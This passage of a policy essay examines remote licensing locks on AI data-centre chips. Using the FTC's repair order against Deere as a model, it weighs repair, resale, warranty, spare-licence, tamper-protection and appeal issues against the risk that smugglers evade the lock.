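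Newer figures are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a training job on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the chips' memory was the most common source of trouble. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day, but the count includes problems such as servers that had only slowed down.

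Many of these failures don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, where restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and from a study of 256 chips, where a restart could fix 73%. These figures are too far apart to suggest a typical share.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes software that takes a faulty server out of use and tries to repair it by rebooting it, cutting and restoring its power, or handing it to the vendor. The server must then pass a test lasting two to two and a half hours that puts its chips and connections under heavy load. Replacing hardware takes much longer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes three to five days in a simulation, but describes this as probably too short when parts are scarce.

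Data centres can prepare for such delays better than farmers can. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in use, while few farmers keep a spare combine. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied a supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips and estimated that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures. The spares would need licences too, or they could not replace failed chips.

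### Warranties and the workshops that repair banned chips

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. In the six months to 26 July 2026, it used $589 million of the money it sets aside for warranty claims, up from $236 million a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026), though it had also sold far more chips.

Owners of smuggled chips in China have no such warranty, because Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found that about a dozen small companies were doing repairs instead, mostly on H100s and the older A100s, some of which had been running around the clock for years. One company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, charging between $1,400 and $2,800 each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second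 could repair 200 a month and charged about 10% of the chip's original price.

At full capacity, these two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year, or just under 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically," but the workshops' orders suggest that it is viable.

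A licence would make the workshops' job harder, because replacing a fan or a faulty memory part would not give the chip a valid licence. But these companies already employ technicians who open AI chips' circuit boards. The cost model assumed that a physical attack on the lock would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a chip. If unlocking a chip was worth $25,000, a workshop that learned to remove the lock for about the price of an ordinary repair would find the attack very profitable. A well-made lock should be much harder to defeat than a chip is to repair, but its designers would have to ensure that.

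### What a licence would do to repairs

Petrie's licence names one chip by its identity number, so a replacement chip would need a new licence. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips that had eight hardware failures in a year, a rate of 6.25%. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would need about 12 replacement licences a week. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher hardware failure rate at IBM, 2% to 5% a month. If that rate applied to chips, the same owner would need 200 to 500 replacement licences a month.

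Software could handle either number. An owner might falsely report that a working chip had failed, hoping to run both it and its replacement. But the authority would stop renewing the old chip's licence, so the owner could run both only until that licence expired.

Repairs that involve switching off the power would cause more trouble, because in Petrie's design a chip loses its licence when it loses power. A technician who changed a power supply would need a new licence just to test the server. Reflection had several power failures that made all its chips unusable at once. Under Petrie's design, each chip would then have needed a new licence before work could resume.

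In RAND's version, a chip without a licence would still run at 1% of its normal speed, but in a training run this could be worse than a complete stop. The chips have to wait for one another at every step, so one very slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Monitoring software would need to remove such a chip from the job quickly.

Licences would also need to keep working if the authority's servers failed. Reflection had a similar problem on a small scale when the digital credentials that identified its programs to other systems expired mid-run and crashed the job. Its engineers changed the software to keep retrying, but the fix missed the planned release and they had to add it during the run. If owners of chips with seven-day licences applied for renewal with two days left, an outage of less than two days would stop only the chips that had lost power in the meantime.

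An isolated data centre would have to keep spare licences on site for those chips. But spares also let an owner keep working after the authority has refused a renewal. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could pass the EU's training threshold within 12 days, so a two-week reserve would be too large if the purpose were to interrupt dangerous training runs. Two or three days' worth would cover most repairs.

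### Selling a used chip

The buyer of a second-hand tractor can at least drive it, but the buyer of a licensed chip would depend on the authority to keep issuing licences. A sensible buyer would want the authority's approval before paying, and a seller might have to accept a lower price from the few buyers who qualified. Licensing would also make chips much less attractive to thieves, as immobilisers do for tractors, because owners could report stolen chips to the authority.

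The V100s in *DumpsterCluster* cost about $60 each. A licence fee of $5 a month would add as much as the purchase price every year. Licensing them would also do little for safety, since chips that old are far slower than current ones. The authority could permanently release a chip from licensing once it fell far enough behind current chips.

A chipmaker might prefer that old chips stopped working so that customers had to buy new ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that companies could use hardware controls to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who break Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of cheaper gaming chips to train AI. Blocking this would help Nvidia charge different customers different prices. If the chipmaker also delivered the licences, it could give second-hand buyers slow service and claim that security was the reason. Farmers accused Deere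 of much the same thing, so the law should leave resale decisions to the authority.

The chipmaker could also go bankrupt. An authority with its own signing key could still issue licences, but there might be nobody left to fix the firmware. The Deere order requires the company to give the government 30 days' notice before it dissolves or merges. Thirty days would be too short to find someone to take over a chip's firmware. It would be safer for the chipmaker to deposit its source code and signing keys with a trusted third party from the start, although the keys could then be stolen from the third party too.

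### Whether repair laws cover data centres

State repair laws would probably do little to help chip owners. According to Arnold & Porter, laws in California, Colorado, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington covered consumer electronics and other products by January 2026, and laws in Connecticut and Texas were due to follow later that year. AI chips for data centres are not consumer products in the ordinary sense. New York's law, for example, excludes equipment that manufacturers sell only under contracts with businesses or governments.

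In 2026 Colorado legislators considered a bill to exempt information technology intended for critical infrastructure from the state's repair laws. Such an exemption could cover many data centres, depending on who decides what counts as critical. Supporters of these exemptions worry that repair tools could help attackers, which is a more serious concern for a power station's servers than for a phone. But a data centre that can't get repair tools has to wait for the manufacturer to make repairs, which is also a risk to critical infrastructure.

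Even a repair law that covered AI chips would not clearly require anyone to issue a licence. It would require the manufacturer to share parts and tools, but the authority would decide whether the chip could run. Chip owners would therefore need protections in the licensing law.

### The Deere order as a model for chip licences

The FTC's order against Deere is a useful list of such protections because it is meant to give owners fair access while leaving the company in control of its software. The table lists seven of the order's terms, adapted for AI chips, with an estimate of how much each would help someone determined to evade the licence.

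| Term of the Deere order | Version for a chip licence | Help to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access for independent repairers | The same manuals, parts and repair tools as the chipmaker's own partners | Small, if tools that can alter the firmware stay restricted |
| Resetting security functions after a repair | A short licence for testing a repaired chip | Very large if a tool can switch off the check, small if the authority signs each reset |
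| Offline operation | A few days of spare licences on site | Some, because spares delay a cut-off |
| Price factors | A fee close to the cost of issuing licences | None |
| No retaliation | No refusals for using an independent repairer, buying second-hand or complaining | None, if the authority can still act on evidence of tampering |
| Outside reporting | Published figures on refusals, delays and outages | Little, if security details stay private |
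| Expiry date | Permanent release of each chip after a set number of years | Some, because old chips become free to use |

Equal access would help smugglers mainly by keeping their chips working. Workshops in Shenzhen already do this without Nvidia's tools, so withholding the tools from every independent repairer would achieve little. The order allows Deere to require a machine's owner to consent before an independent repairer uses the tools on it. A chip repair tool could go further and work only on chips whose owners the authority had approved. The main exception to equal access should be engineering tools that can read or change a chip's protected memory, since people could use them to break the lock.

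Only some of the order's price factors would apply to a licensing authority, which has no dealers whose discounts it could match and no competitors whose prices it could compare. Its costs and the owner's ability to pay would still be relevant, and a low fee would make the lock safer. In the cost model's example, an attack that could be copied freely cost $20 million to develop and $100 to use on each chip. An approved owner of 10,000 chips would save money by evading a one-year licence only if the fee was above $2,100 a chip. Smugglers can't buy a licence, so the fee doesn't affect their decision.

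If retaliation were banned, a court would need a way to tell it from enforcement. An owner whom the authority had caught tampering would claim that the authority was retaliating. Requiring the authority to give written reasons for each refusal would help the court decide, but those reasons could reveal how the authority detects tampering, so the court might have to see some of the evidence in private.

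Deere's reports to the FTC must list the customer, date and price of every sale of its repair tools. A similar list for chip licences would show how many AI chips each owner had, which competitors and foreign spies would want to know. The authority could give inspectors the full list and publish only totals, such as how many owners had waited more than a day for a renewal.

An expiry date on a chip's licence requirement would free the owner, whereas farmers lose their guaranteed access when the Deere order ends after ten years. Ending the requirement after, say, seven years would give up little control, because by then the chip would be well behind the frontier. But Petrie's chips would lose even a permanent licence in a power cut, so the chipmaker would have to supply firmware without the licence check. That firmware must work only on the old model, because otherwise it would unlock newer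 chips too.

### Resetting the lock after a repair

The hardest term to adapt is Deere's duty to let owners and independent repairers disable or reset any lock that interferes with a repair. This is reasonable for tractors, since a farmer who misuses the unlocking tool gains little beyond a working tractor. But a smuggler could use a similar tool to switch off the licence check on an AI chip, and one leaked copy could unlock every chip of that model.

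A better override would expire automatically, as the EPA recommends for emissions shutdowns. The authority could issue a repair licence that named one chip and lasted four hours, long enough for a full test like Reflection's. The repairer would get a signed file and never hold the authority's key.

An owner could abuse this by reporting faults that didn't exist. Suppose the authority allowed two four-hour repair licences per chip each month. An owner with 10,000 chips could then run each one for eight hours out of 720, equivalent to running about 111 chips all month. Reporting faults on all 10,000 chips at once would also look very suspicious.

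Tamper protection makes repair more difficult. O'Gara and colleagues consider it essential against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments. A protected chip might erase its private key if someone opened its case, and a technician replacing a faulty part inside would trigger the same sensors as an attacker. The chip would then need a new key, and anyone able to install one could also give a smuggled chip a new identity.

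One answer is to always replace such chips rather than repair them. This suits a large data centre with a warranty. After the warranty ends, though, an owner might have to throw away a $25,000 chip because of a fault that a Shenzhen workshop would fix for less than $3,000. Another answer is to let only the chipmaker's partners install new keys, but this would recreate the dealer monopoly that farmers fought for years.

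A fairer compromise would be for the authority to approve and inspect independent workshops. Each workshop would need the authority's signature for every new key, and the authority could cut off a workshop that processed far more chips than its customers' likely breakages would explain. A smuggler might still bribe a technician, but could get only a limited number of chips through. Chip owners would have less freedom to repair than farmers now have, and it's hard to see how to give them more without making the licence easy to evade.

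### Appealing against a refusal

A farmer who complains that Deere has violated the FTC order may be left with a broken tractor until the government acts. A chip owner who appealed a refused licence would have a similar problem, because the chips would stop working long before most courts could hear the case.

The law could let an owner keep a small share of their chips running during an appeal, enough to serve existing customers or recover data but not to continue a large training run. If the authority kept renewing licences until the appeal was over, someone training a dangerous model would appeal just to gain time. A specialist judge could rule within a few days.

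The burden of proof could depend on what the applicant stands to lose. A new applicant might reasonably have to show that it qualifies. An owner who has already bought chips and followed the rules should expect renewal unless the authority shows a good reason to refuse. If the authority failed to answer, the owner could automatically receive an extension. Attackers might then try to overload the authority with applications to trigger extensions, so these would have to be brief and available only to owners the authority had already approved.

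These safeguards would matter most to honest owners, and none would help a smuggler, who couldn't appeal without admitting to having the chips.

### Renting computing time instead

Many of these problems disappear if the customer never owns the chip. A cloud company that rents out computing time keeps the hardware in its own data centre, does the repairs, and can refuse service without any lock on the chip. Customers can't take the chip to a laboratory, so physical attacks are no longer a concern unless the cloud company takes part.

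Renting also makes it clearer who controls the machine. Danny Wood felt he was only renting a tractor he had bought, whereas a cloud customer knows from the start that access can end. Nvidia has accepted such terms itself, committing $36 billion to rent capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips. The contracts let those companies stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to others at higher rates.

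Renting can cost heavy users more than buying. At the earlier illustrative prices of $2 an hour to rent a chip and $25,000 to buy one, the rent would exceed the purchase price after about 17 months of constant use. Buyers also pay for electricity, buildings and staff, so the real difference would be smaller.

The provider would still have to find out who its customers were and what they were doing. A company could try to hide a large training run by dividing it among several providers or renting through shell companies. Closer monitoring would make this harder but could expose customers' trade secrets. The authority would also have to trust the provider, which could secretly sell its chips or serve customers it was supposed to refuse. A remote licence might still be useful for providers in countries where inspectors have little access.

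Foreign governments would have the strongest reasons to refuse. A ministry that bought licensed chips would have at least until the current licence expired to find an alternative or negotiate, whereas if it rented chips from a company abroad, the provider could cut it off within minutes.
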